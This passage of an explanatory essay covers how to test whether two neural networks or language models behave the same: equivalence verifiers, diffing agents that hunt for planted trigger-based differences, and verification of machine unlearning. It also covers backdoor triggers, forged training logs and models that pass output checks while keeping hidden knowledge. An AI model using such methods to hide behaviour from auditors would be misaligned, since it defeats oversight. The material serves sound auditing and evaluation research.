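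ReLU units complicate the calculation, because a unit may be on for part of the region and off for the rest. But the difference between two ReLU outputs lies between zero and the difference between their inputs, so a ReLU never makes the difference larger. VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues built, also tracks how each value depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds than plain ranges. If the final bound is still too loose, VeryDiff cuts the region in half and checks each half separately.

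Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on collision-avoidance networks with 5–30% of their units removed and on a digit-reading network with 5% removed. Each tool had two minutes per test to determine whether two networks were ε-equivalent on one region. The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier.

| Networks | Tool | Proved equivalent | Found a counterexample | Undecided |
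|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (306 questions) | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 3 |
| Collision avoidance (306 questions) | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 35 |
| Digit reading (701 questions) | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | 287 |
| Digit reading (701 questions) | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 416 |

VeryDiff was typically about 15 times as fast on the collision-avoidance questions that both tools solved. The gain on digits came almost entirely from tracking the difference. When Teuber and colleagues switched it off, VeryDiff proved equivalence for only 23 of the 701 questions.

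These are tiny networks. The digit-reading network has two layers of 100 units, and even so VeryDiff left about 41% of the questions undecided.

### Equivalence only where the reference model is confident

Tracking the difference did not help with top-1 equivalence. On one set of digit questions, VeryDiff proved 885 cases with tracking and 895 without.

Teuber and colleagues explain why it is hard to prove top-1 equivalence, which requires two networks to give the same top answer, by bounding the difference between their outputs. Suppose the verifier has proved that the lead of answer A over answer B differs by at most 0.5 between the two networks. If A leads by 2 points in the reference network, it must lead by at least 1.5 in the candidate. But if A leads by only 0.1 in the reference network, B might lead in the candidate. Top-1 equivalence also covers inputs on which the reference network's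 top two answers are nearly tied, and no realistic bound is tight enough to guarantee that the candidate gives the same top answer on those inputs.

They also argue that proving top-1 equivalence on a large region is "typically impossible", because pruning always changes some answers. Equivalence is easier to prove on small boxes around known inputs, but a guarantee for pictures almost identical to one test image gives little information about other pictures.

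They therefore propose a weaker requirement. The candidate must choose the same answer as the reference network wherever the reference network gives its answer a probability of at least c. Networks of this kind turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each answer's probability proportional to e raised to its score. If A has a probability of at least c, any other answer has at most 1 − c, so

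score of A − score of B ≥ ln( c / (1 − c) )

When c is 0.9, A leads by at least ln 9, or about 2.2 points. Proving that the lead changes by less than this between the networks is therefore enough to show that A leads in both.

This definition constrains the candidate only on inputs where the reference network's confidence is high. If the reference network gives its top answer a probability of 60%, the candidate can give a different answer a probability of 99% and still pass at c = 0.9. An engineer who expects trouble on unfamiliar inputs might worry about these low-confidence cases.

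Teuber and colleagues tried the weaker requirement on 40 pruned networks that classify showers of particles, a task from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They tested each network with five region sizes and eight values of c, from 0.5 to 0.9999999, for a total of 1,600 cases. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, but found a counterexample in 1,427 (89%). On the cases that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast.

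Some of these failures are unsurprising, because pruning had badly damaged 17 of the 40 networks, cutting their accuracy from about 75% to below 60%. Each network accounts for 40 questions, so the damaged ones can explain at most 680 of the counterexamples. At least 747 of the 920 questions about the other 23 networks, or 81%, therefore also produced counterexamples. Most of those 23 were within a percentage point of their original's accuracy and would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. However, the regions are defined by ranges of input values, and some of the counterexamples may describe particle showers that never occur in nature.

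### How hard the problem is in general

Earlier work had shown that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for top-1 equivalence. A counterexample is quick to check once found. But a method that could always quickly find one or show that none exists would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

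Jagielski and colleagues similarly prove that testing whether two networks are exactly functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who has both networks' weights. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. They build two networks whose outputs differ only on inputs that encode a solution, so anyone who can tell whether the networks are equivalent can also tell whether a solution exists.

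Checking whether two networks agree on every input is even harder without their weights. Jagielski and colleagues describe a network with 3k units in its hidden layer that outputs zero on all but a fraction p⁻ᵏ of its inputs, where p is the number of values each component of an input can take. For ordinary image pixels, p is 256, so with k = 10 the network has just 30 hidden units and its output differs from zero on about one input in 10²⁴. Someone who could only query it might need about 10²⁴ queries to tell it from a network that always outputs zero. At a billion queries a second, this would take nearly 40 million years.

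These theorems describe the hardest cases, which someone can build on purpose. They don't show that every pair of networks is hard to compare, and VeryDiff settled all but three of the collision-avoidance questions. A model compressed in good faith may be much easier to check than one an opponent designed to pass.

### Setting aside a small share of the inputs

One compromise is to tolerate disagreement on a very small part of the region. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call two models f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if

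Pr_{x∈S} [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Under this definition, two models behave the same if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a share δ of the inputs. When δ is zero, the bound must hold on every input, including the worst one.

Carlini and colleagues reconstructed small networks by sending queries, and reported two error bounds for the copies, one that holds for all but one input in a billion and one that holds for every input. The two can differ widely. For a copy of a 210-parameter network made by an earlier method, the first was about 0.0008 and the second about 0.095. If the largest allowed error, ε, were 0.01, this copy would pass by the first bound and fail by the second.

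Their own copies were far closer. They reconstructed a digit-reading network with about 100,000 parameters in less than an hour, using roughly three million queries, and the copy's error on its worst input was about 0.00000003. So a model can pass a worst-case standard, at least when someone has recovered the reference model's weights almost exactly.

The compromise gives little protection against an opponent. Even with δ set at one in a billion, the 30-unit network described above would count as equivalent to a network that always outputs zero, because the two differ on such a small share of inputs. Whoever built the 30-unit network would know which inputs those are and could send them.

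*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) defends a similar compromise for compressed networks in vehicles and robots. It calls the worst-case requirement "overly stringent" because a single bad input causes a failure, however rare that input is, and the failure doesn't show how much the networks differ. Two compressed networks might both fail, even though one deviates on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%. *SimCert* instead asks for proof that the outputs stay within ε of each other on at least a share γ of the input region.

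Proofs about the share of inputs on which two networks stay close can also be loose. In one example, the input is a random number x between −1 and 1, and the difference between the networks lies somewhere between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. The usual statistical inequality guarantees that the difference stays within 0.5 on at least 13.9% of inputs, and an improved method guarantees 23.6%. But the lower limit drops below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56, and the upper limit never reaches 0.5, so the two limits actually guarantee about 78%. This is easy to work out by hand when the networks take a single number, but much harder when they take thousands.

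Measuring shares by volume has a deeper problem. Li and colleagues count every part of the region equally, which is itself a choice of reference distribution, and often a strange one. If the region contains all possible images, nearly all of its volume is meaningless noise, so two networks could agree on 99.9% of it and still disagree on every photograph ever taken.

### How far these proofs are from language models

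In 2026, α,β-CROWN again won the yearly verifier competition that Ladner and colleagues organise, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. One of the benchmark networks had 138 million parameters, so size alone doesn't rule out a proof. However, the questions about that network concern small changes to the pixels of particular images.

Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify, so the competition's benchmark for image-reading transformers uses two small models, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and at most three layers. Each test checks only whether one model's answer stays the same when every colour value in one image changes by at most 1/255. Gemma-2-9b, a modest language model by current standards, has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as either model.

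Text is also an awkward input because a verifier works on a continuous box of numbers, and no natural box contains every way of phrasing a request. One of the competition's benchmarks uses sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units then classifies the list. The tools verify only the small network, so the proof doesn't cover the language model.

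Even a correct proof may not quite apply to the program that people run, because verifiers usually model networks with exact arithmetic, while real computers round their results. Verifiers also contain errors. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

The field may now move faster. The competition has adopted a new format that can describe a question about several networks at once, which is necessary for comparing models. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was "vibe-coded", meaning written largely by prompting an AI system. Theoretical work on language models has also begun. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) connects transformers with weighted automata, which are simpler mathematical machines that assign a number to each string of symbols. It also gives a statistical test of whether two such automata define the same distribution,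 within a tolerance.

Something close to a proof is already practical for the narrower question of whether two programs that run the same language model, with the same weights, compute the same function. In *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026) compare models in Transformers, a widely used reference library, with their faster versions in vLLM. Their tool, Emerge, breaks both programs into individual operations, runs them on the same input, and records which intermediate results match. It then searches for a general rule that explains each match. For example, one program may store a table of weights with its rows and columns swapped, and use a different operation to compensate. Once the tool has validated a rule, it treats the two steps as equal and continues until it can treat the final outputs as equal or finds where the programs differ.

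This method requires no choice of inputs when a rule can be proved by algebra. But Emerge can't inspect the code of some specialised operations, so it tests the rule on random values, which doesn't prove those steps. Zhan and colleagues report that it detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight others that developers later confirmed. The method could catch honest mistakes by companies that host open models. It can't compare a student model with its teacher, or a model before and after fine-tuning, because their weights differ.

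### Searching for the largest disagreement

When no proof is possible, an evaluator can still look for the inputs on which two models disagree most. With access to the weights, a program can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would affect the disagreement, make the changes that increase it, and repeat. General-purpose verifiers often try this kind of attack before they attempt a proof. Teuber and colleagues suspect this is why α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples on the digit questions while VeryDiff found 62.

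An evaluator who doesn't have the models' weights can start from a large pool of inputs. In a maximum discrepancy competition, two models process the whole pool, and people examine only the inputs on which the outputs differ most. Vision scientists use a related method with controversial stimuli, which are images chosen or created so that two models give conflicting answers. Human judgements of those images then show which model is closer to human perception. Selecting inputs by disagreement saves reviewers time. If two models disagree on 100 of a million prompts, a reviewer who reads the 100 with the largest differences will see every disagreement, whereas 100 random prompts will probably include none.

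A pool of inputs can reveal only the differences that those inputs bring out. In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team described "diffing agents", which write their own prompts. Each agent is a language model instructed to find and confirm a difference in behaviour between two other models. It starts from a simple prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday. It can then send any prompts to both models and ask for up to five replies at a time from each. It has ten turns to form a hypothesis, test it on new prompts and try to disprove it. At the end, it must either report a difference and when it occurs, or state that it found none. The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

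Several of the differences it found between Google's own models would be hard to guess in advance:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the prompt mentioned it.
- Gemini 3 Flash, asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, always chose a male hero and often named him Elias Thorne.
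- Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every reply with an extra line break, even when told not to.

A capability benchmark would probably miss all three differences, which vary greatly in importance. Under a strict measure, the line break would make the two models differ on every prompt, but few users would care.

To measure how often the agent reports differences that don't exist, the team also gave it two copies of the same model. The rate of false reports was low, and the team expects that further work could reduce it. The agent's instructions set a 5% significance level. If each run had a 5% chance of a false report, 50 runs on identical models would produce two or three on average, so any single finding needs a separate check. The team suggests having one agent propose a hypothesis and another confirm it.

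### Planted differences, found and missed

To see what the agent could find, the team planted differences in one of the two models. Each had a trigger and a behaviour. When a prompt contained the trigger, the model received a hidden instruction to reply in French, to avoid the letter "e" or to use British spelling. The triggers ranged from very common to absent among the 50 starting prompts:

| Trigger | Starting prompts that contained it |
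|---|---|
| Written in English | 50 |
| Under 30 words | 50 |
| Gives a direct command | 34 |
| Contains a number | 22 |
| Uses quotation marks to highlight text | 6 |
| Mentions an animal | 4 |
| Contains spelling errors | 0 |

The team expected rare triggers to be harder to find, since the agent would have to happen upon them in its own prompts. The agent sometimes found them. In one run it worked out that a model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. In another it discovered that a model answered short English prompts in French, and it estimated the cutoff at about 175 to 180 characters, close to the actual 30 words. But in one test with the spelling-error trigger, it reported only that the two models answered differently when asked whether they were Gemini, and scored zero.

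The agent was generally better at identifying what had changed in a model than which prompts triggered the change, which matters for judging how serious a difference is. In one test, a model switched its style of indenting computer code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the indentation but never connected it with animals, so its report made a rare quirk look like a general one. Access to both models still helped. A similar agent with access to only the altered model missed the indentation and reported that the model kept naming cats and dogs Barnaby.

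Hidden instructions are an artificial way to change a model, so the team also tested a version of Gemma-2-9b that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. For example, it would answer a question about what to wear to a wedding as if a woman had asked. The agent never found this behaviour, but it did report that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter replies with less formatting, answered puzzles without showing its work, and was less likely to mention that it was an AI when safety was at stake. Spot checks suggested that these differences were real.

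Google DeepMind blames the agent less than the fine-tuned model, which had changed in many ways besides the intended one. That defence is fair if the purpose is to find out what fine-tuning did to a model, since a developer would want to know about the side effects, but poor if the purpose is to rule out a particular kind of harm. Each run reports at most one difference, so obvious but harmless changes can use up all 50 runs while a less obvious and more harmful one goes unreported.

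### Whether every pair of models fails

The most common objection to judging models on the worst input is that any two distinct models differ on some input, so no two would count as the same. This is nearly true of language models even when their weights are identical, because machines round differently. If two words are almost equally likely, rounding can decide which one ranks first, and top-1 equivalence then fails. The results on particle showers suggest that a claim of equivalence can fail even when it is restricted to confident answers.

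The worst-input view works better with a tolerance above zero and a narrower idea of which differences count. A developer could ignore spelling, length and line breaks, and ask only whether the candidate model helps with any request that the reference model refuses. This is still a worst-case test, though two models that differ on every prompt could in principle pass it. It seems the most defensible form of the view for a model that opponents will attack. But the developer has to know which harm to look for, and Google DeepMind's agents are valuable partly because they find changes that nobody had listed.

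Another weakness of search is that its result depends on the searcher. A better agent, more turns or a luckier starting prompt might reveal a serious difference that an earlier search missed, so two auditors may reach different verdicts on the same pair of models without either making a mistake. Someone can also hide a backdoor so well that no efficient search will find it.

Finding a trigger also doesn't show how often it occurs in real use. Quotation marks appeared in 12% of the agent's starting prompts, but another model wrote those prompts, so the figure doesn't show how often real users type them. An evaluator who has found a trigger can count how often it appears in a random sample of real prompts. If it appears in 30 of 10,000, and the models' outputs on those prompts have nothing in common, it adds about 0.003 to D. A hospital can use the count to estimate how often its staff are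 likely to meet the problem, but not how often an opponent who already knows the trigger will use it. If the search finds no trigger, the evaluator can judge that result only by how often the same search finds planted differences.

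## The view that no set of inputs is enough

Suppose an evaluator ran two models on every possible text and got identical outputs each time. The models would then count as behaving the same even under the worst-input view with a tolerance of zero. Some researchers think an important question would remain open, because the models could still contain different knowledge and respond differently to further training.

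A tiny example shows how. Two networks each answer questions with a number, which they compute by multiplying an internal value h by a weight v. In both networks v is zero, so both answer 0 to everything. But in the knowing network h is the correct answer to the question, while in the ignorant network h is always zero. Someone now trains each network on a single question whose answer is 3. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, reduces the squared error by changing v by

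2 × (step size) × (correct answer − network's answer) × h

With a step size of 0.05, v rises by 2 × 0.05 × 3 × 3 = 0.9 in the knowing network and stays at zero in the ignorant one. The knowing network now outputs 4.5 for a question it wasn't trained on, whose correct answer is 5, while the ignorant network still outputs 0.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. For any two networks f and g, one can build a third that gives exactly g's outputs on every input and also contains all of f's internal features, connected to the output by weights of zero. If g is an oracle model and f is the original model that saw the forget set, the combined network matches the oracle's outputs but still stores everything the original learned. An auditor therefore cannot distinguish the combined network from the oracle using any score computed from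 outputs alone.

### Unlearning as a comparison between distributions of models

The formal definition of unlearning covers more than a model's outputs. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) begins with an email from the UK Biobank, which holds medical and genetic records on half a million people. The Biobank had written to tell researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted anyone to use their data. Researchers had already trained thousands of models on the Biobank's data.

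Let A be a training procedure, D a dataset and D₋ᵢ the same dataset without record i. A deletion procedure R receives the dataset, the trained model and the number of the record to delete. Ginart and colleagues require that, for every dataset and every record,

R(D, A(D), i) has the same distribution as A(D₋ᵢ)

Training usually involves chance, so deletion and retraining can each produce different models on different runs. This condition requires the deletion procedure to produce every possible model with the same probability as retraining would. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) states the same condition for a whole forget set.

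Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relax the condition with a tolerance ε. A removal procedure M achieves ε-certified removal if, for every dataset D, every record x and every set T of models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P( M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T ) / P( A(D without x) ∈ T ) ≤ e^ε

If ε is 0.1 and 20% of retrained models have some property, then between 18.1% and 22.1% of the models the removal procedure produces must have it too. A looser version also allows a small additional difference in probability, δ.

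The property can be anything that someone could work out from a model's weights. For example, it could be that the model answers a certain prompt with a certain word, that one weight is exactly zero, or that the model learns Korean within 500 training steps. A procedure that meets the condition therefore matches retraining both in its models' outputs and in how they respond to later training. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) restates the condition for sets of outputs on a given input. That version is weaker, because the combined network that hides the original's features could satisfy it.

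D measures the average divergence between two finished models on inputs from π. The definition of unlearning compares two procedures, without reference to inputs. It usually can't be checked on one finished model, just as one toss can't show whether a coin is fair.

Guo and colleagues give an example in which close outputs are not enough to show that a training record's influence has been removed. In a simple linear model, each training record determines a separate weight, which is exactly zero if the record was absent. Suppose a removal procedure leaves that weight at 0.0001. The model's prediction for the record then differs from a retrained model's by only 0.0001, which is within almost any tolerance, but anyone who reads the weight can tell that the record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues add randomness during training to hide such leftovers, and prove that this works for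 linear models.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues achieve exact deletion in a different kind of model. They design its internal features by hand and fit only the last stage to data, using formulas in which the training records appear as sums. To delete a record, they subtract its share of the sums and recheck any choices that the deletion could have changed. The method uses only the request, the current model and some stored information. They call this the strongest kind of unlearning, citing Sekhari and colleagues (2021). Apart from rounding, the results matched retraining in all 2,400 deletion requests they tried. But the fully hand-designed model identified only about 49% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 92.7% for an ordinary network in the same study.

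Exact deletion doesn't guarantee privacy either. An attacker with the models from before and after a deletion could usually identify the deleted records. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues deleted records in batches and compared one deleted record with one other, the attack ranked the deleted one as more likely to have been deleted 89–98% of the time.

### Why a finished model can't prove how someone made it

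Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that even a model's weights can't prove that its owner unlearned anything. A network usually learns from small batches of records. At each step, the training program calculates how each record in the batch would change the weights and applies the average. Different batches can produce the same average. For example, three records that would move a weight by 2, 4 and 6 have an average of 4, and so do three others that would move it by 3, 4 and 5. A company that must forget the record responsible for the 6 could leave its model unchanged and claim to have used the other batch.

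Thudi and colleagues call this forging. In a real network, the original and replacement batches must produce nearly the same values for all the weights at once, and experiments on standard models and datasets showed that this is possible. A company could falsify its whole training log by keeping every intermediate version of the model and replacing only the batches that contained the unwanted record. An auditor who repeated each step would get almost the same weights as those in the log, and auditors have to allow for small rounding differences.

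The same weights could then count as both learned and unlearned. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for the algorithm that produced the model. A model's owner can support a claim of unlearning only with evidence that they ran the right algorithm. Thudi and colleagues suggest providing this evidence through verifiable computation, which lets an outsider confirm that a program ran as stated.

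Forging shows that training without the record could have produced these weights, but Ginart and colleagues' definition concerns how often such training would produce them. Ordinary training picks batches at random and might almost never pick the forged ones. Thudi and colleagues answer that an owner could choose batches at rates that reproduce the original distribution of models. But that would change how the training procedure picks batches, and the definition holds the procedure fixed. Their argument seems strong against an auditor who accepts weights or logs as proof, and weaker against the definition.

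### Matching outputs, different speeds of relearning

The combined network in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' proof is artificial. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary training also leaves hidden knowledge behind. They trained a model to copy a real oracle, which is the best possible target for unlearning.

Lee and colleagues' original model was a language model with 100 million parameters, trained on about a billion tokens of English web text and a billion of Korean. English was the retain set and Korean the forget set. The oracle had the same architecture but was trained only on the English. They then trained the original to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages by minimising the KL divergence between them, and did the same with a randomly initialised network. In both cases the divergence fell towards zero.

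Next they trained all three networks on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean text the original had seen. They measured how well each network predicted Korean text it had not trained on. They repeated this with ten learning rates (the size of each change to the weights) and recorded the best result at each point, to represent the most successful attacker.

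| Network | Starting point | Outputs before relearning | Relearning Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random weights, then English text | The standard of comparison | Slow |
| Matched original | English and Korean text, then the oracle's outputs | Almost the same as the oracle's | Fast |
| Matched fresh network | Random weights, then the oracle's outputs | Almost the same as the oracle's | About as slow as the oracle |

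The matched original relearned faster than the other two at every learning rate. An auditor who compared outputs on English and Korean documents would have passed both matched networks.

A second experiment used arithmetic and larger networks of about 300 million parameters. The retain set contained addition and subtraction, and the forget set contained multiplication and division, both as equations and as short word problems. The oracle trained on addition, subtraction and ordinary English. Again, the matched original recovered the forgotten skill quickly, but the matched fresh network did not.

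The likely explanation is that copying the oracle taught the original to stop using its Korean without erasing it. Lee and colleagues support this with a method that damages a model before repairing it. They first suppress the unwanted skill with an existing unlearning technique, then shrink the weights and mix in random noise:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise

Finally, they train the damaged network to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. α sets how much of the old network to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. Relearning became slower as they raised α from 0.1 to 0.8. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute that retraining takes. This is the pattern one would expect if the leftover knowledge sits in the old weights.

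The results were less clear on a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. The method slowed relearning, but the model also scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and some other methods had a similar trade-off.

The experiment doesn't quite prove that no input could have exposed the difference. The divergence approached zero without reaching it, and Lee and colleagues measured it on the same kinds of documents they used for matching. Some unusual prompt might still have brought out the matched original's Korean. However, the proof by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows that such a prompt need not exist.

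Bhattacharjee and colleagues found even faster recovery in an image classifier with a backdoor, a planted trigger that makes the network give an attacker's chosen answer. They assumed the defender had found only 10% of the images used to plant it. Editing one layer cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, depending on the kind of trigger. When the edit was in the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images restored the success rate to between 76% and 100%, while a clean network given the same step stayed at 1–2%. Retraining without the known images did not help, because the network learned the trigger again from the other 90%, so a retrained model is a reliable oracle only if the list of data it leaves out is complete.

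### Checking the inside of a network

Relearning tests show what a network has kept, but they take time and need access to training. An auditor could instead examine representations, the lists of numbers that a network's layers compute on the way to an answer. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, propose this because a company can pass output checks without changing its model's representations.

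Their verifier receives the original model, the model that the company claims has unlearned, the forget set and an equally large sample of retained data. It runs both models on all the examples and measures four kinds of change in each one:

- which internal units respond most strongly
- how far the direction of the representation has moved
- which other examples have the most similar representations
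- how closely the example still resembles others of its own class

It then subtracts the average change on retained examples from the average change on forgotten ones, so that drift across the whole model doesn't count. It repeatedly shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" and recalculates to find out how large a gap chance produces. It accepts the claim only if the second-largest of the four gaps is larger than chance would explain, so at least two measures must agree.

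Zhou and colleagues tested the verifier on image classifiers, with six unlearning methods and three datasets. It was right 98.9% of the time when the request covered a whole class or person and 94.9% of the time when it covered individual images. The best output-based check they compared it with scored 5.8 and 5.1 percentage points lower. The auditor doesn't need weights, gradients or training logs, but must run both models in software that exposes their representations. The auditor must also trust that software and can't be sure that the company uses the same model for its customers.

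When measuring accuracy, Zhou and colleagues counted a verdict as right if the verifier accepted a model that had gone through an unlearning method, whether or not the result matched an oracle. The verifier compares a model with an earlier version of itself, so it detects a targeted change but can't certify that the data's influence is gone. When the company carried out only 75% of a request, the verifier still accepted 84.2% of claims about classes and 64.7% of claims about individual images.

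In another study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a simplified version of SalUn, one of the methods the verifier usually accepted, against backdoors. The trigger almost stopped working, but much of the backdoor remained. When they trained a new final layer on the network's internal features, the trigger's success rate returned to 79–100%. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that the verifier was wrong, but a network can change a lot internally and still keep what its owner wanted to remove.

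Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare representations with those of retrained networks, which is closer to the definition of unlearning. They use probes, small linear models trained to recover a piece of information from one layer. A network that has never seen the digit 3 can still partly separate 3s from other digits, because 3s share shapes with the digits it was trained on, so a probe score of zero would be the wrong target. The auditor instead retrains several networks without the forget set and checks whether the candidate's scores fall within their range at every layer.

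In one study, researchers tried 14 ways of making a small network forget the digit 3 and compared each result with five retrained networks. Almost every method cut accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, so accuracy couldn't rank the methods, but the probes could. Deleting the network's output for "3" left every probe score unchanged. Some methods kept more information than retraining would, others erased more, and no approximate method stayed within the range of the retrained networks on every probe. Neither study tested language models, and having to retrain a large network several times would make this check very expensive.

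Checks on representations still depend on the choice of inputs, because a network computes a representation only when it processes an input. Zhou and colleagues' verifier needs the forgotten examples. An auditor who has only some of those examples could miss whatever the network retains about the rest.

### Why behaviour may still be the right thing to compare

Networks can differ internally for harmless reasons. Two models retrained without the forget set, starting from different random weights, will organise their features differently. Anyone who compares models' internals must therefore decide how much difference to tolerate, and it's harder to say how much an internal difference matters than how much a wrong answer does.

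Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, judge unlearning by queries rather than by comparing weights. They see no reason to expect similar weights, since approximate unlearning and retraining take different routes through training. They think many output tests fall short mainly because they are crude. Equal average accuracy can hide differences, so they test each record separately and concentrate on those that a model is most likely to have memorised. In one experiment on text, they identified up to 54% of the sequences that a model had supposedly forgotten, while wrongly flagging 1% of sequences it had never seen. Better queries may therefore fix some failures that seem to require inspecting the network's internals.

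In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) count both closeness in weights and closeness in behaviour as approximate unlearning. They warn that a model can pass one test and fail another, so a company can publish only the results that suit it. Guo and colleagues concede that a weaker standard than theirs may satisfy the people who asked for deletion. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to stop repeating their address may not care whether a trace of it remains in a layer that never affects an answer.

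Relearning matters mainly when somebody other than the developer can train the model. If a company publishes the weights, anyone with a suitable computer can train it, and so can a thief who steals unpublished weights. Customers can train it through a fine-tuning service, but not if they can only send prompts. Even then, the developer may train the model again for another purpose, which could unintentionally bring back a suppressed skill.

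A sceptic could object that an attacker who has the forget set has no need to recover it from a model. That is a good objection when the forget set is one person's address, but when it is a broad skill, an attacker with a few relevant documents might recover much more than those documents contain. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the matched original was retrained on a small fraction of what it had originally learned from, and it improved on Korean text that was not part of that retraining.

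How much a model's internals matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital that rents a model only to summarise letters has little reason to care about them. A company that plans to fine-tune a distilled model should care how it responds to training, because a student that matches its teacher now may learn new tasks differently. A developer that claims to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing its weights has the strongest reason to care about the internals.

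### Whether further training is another kind of input

People who prefer to compare behaviour could absorb much of this argument by widening what counts as an input. An ordinary input is a prompt x. A wider one is a pair (z, x), where z is a set of training data with instructions for using it, and x is a prompt that the evaluator sends afterwards. If P_z and Q_z are the two models after training on z, the average divergence becomes

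D′ = E_{(z,x)∼π′} [ d( P_z(·|x), Q_z(·|x) ) ]

When z is empty, this is the ordinary D. D between the matched original and the oracle is close to zero on English and Korean documents, but D′ can be large if π′ includes retraining on Korean.

This seems the right way to treat a model that other people will train, because users then really do send it training data. But somebody must now choose π′, which brings back the earlier disagreement over averages and worst cases. If only a few users retrain the model, an average can again hide a large difference in their results. A developer worried about deliberate misuse would look for the worst z instead, as Lee and colleagues did on a small scale with their ten learning rates. The measured difference also depends on the amount of training. The matched original and the oracle start out almost alike, and both would presumably become fluent with enough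 Korean text, so the gap between them should be widest somewhere in the middle. A test that stops too early or runs too long could miss it.

The wider comparison also changes what counts as the same model. D′ depends on the weights as well as the outputs, because two networks with identical outputs can behave differently after the same training. If retraining counts as an input, a complete list of a model's replies doesn't fully describe how it can behave.

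No kind of input could reveal the difference that concerns Thudi and colleagues, which is whether a company actually retrained its model after a deletion request. Suppose one company retrains without the record it was asked to delete, while another keeps its old model and forges the training log, and both end up with identical weights. The two models give the same replies, respond in the same way to further training and get the same probe scores. A regulator could still reasonably penalise the second company for ignoring the request, but would need evidence of what the company did, because the models behave the same.

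## How the measure of difference changes the verdict

Two evaluators who agree on every input can still reach opposite verdicts if they measure the difference between the outputs in different ways.

Suppose a reference model and a candidate model receive the same question, and every reply is either safe or harmful. The reference model replies harmfully with probability 0.000001 (one in a million), and the candidate does so with probability 0.01. Suppose a second pair of models differs only in how they greet the user. One opens with "Hello" with probability 0.60 and the other with probability 0.61, and both otherwise open with "Hi".

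| Measure | Harmful reply (0.000001 and 0.01) | "Hello" (0.60 and 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL(reference‖candidate) | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| KL(candidate‖reference) | 0.082 | 0.0002 |
| Largest log-ratio | 9.2 | 0.025 |

The KL divergences are in nats, meaning they use natural logarithms. The last row gives the logarithm of the largest factor by which the two probabilities of any answer differ. At a tolerance of 0.02, the candidate that gives harmful replies passes on total variation and on KL(reference‖candidate) but fails on KL(candidate‖reference).

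Top-1 agreement suits a customer whose software always returns the most probable answer, because that customer will never receive the harmful reply from either model. But a customer whose software samples answers will receive it from the candidate about once in a hundred tries.

Total variation measures how much probability has moved but not where it went, so it gives both pairs the same score. It is a reasonable choice when every changed reply matters about equally.

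KL(reference‖candidate) averages the log-ratio over replies that the reference model writes. The reference model writes the harmful reply so rarely that it barely affects the average, and nearly all of the 0.010 comes from the candidate giving the safe reply slightly less often. If the reference model's probability of harm were a million times smaller, the result would still be 0.010. This direction is useful for checking whether the candidate has lost a behavior that the reference model had. If the reference model added a helpline number to 1% of its replies and the candidate to one in a million, KL(reference‖candidate) would be 0.082.

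KL(candidate‖reference) averages over replies the candidate writes, so it is sensitive to behaviour the candidate has gained. A developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning has introduced new behaviour should probably prefer it.

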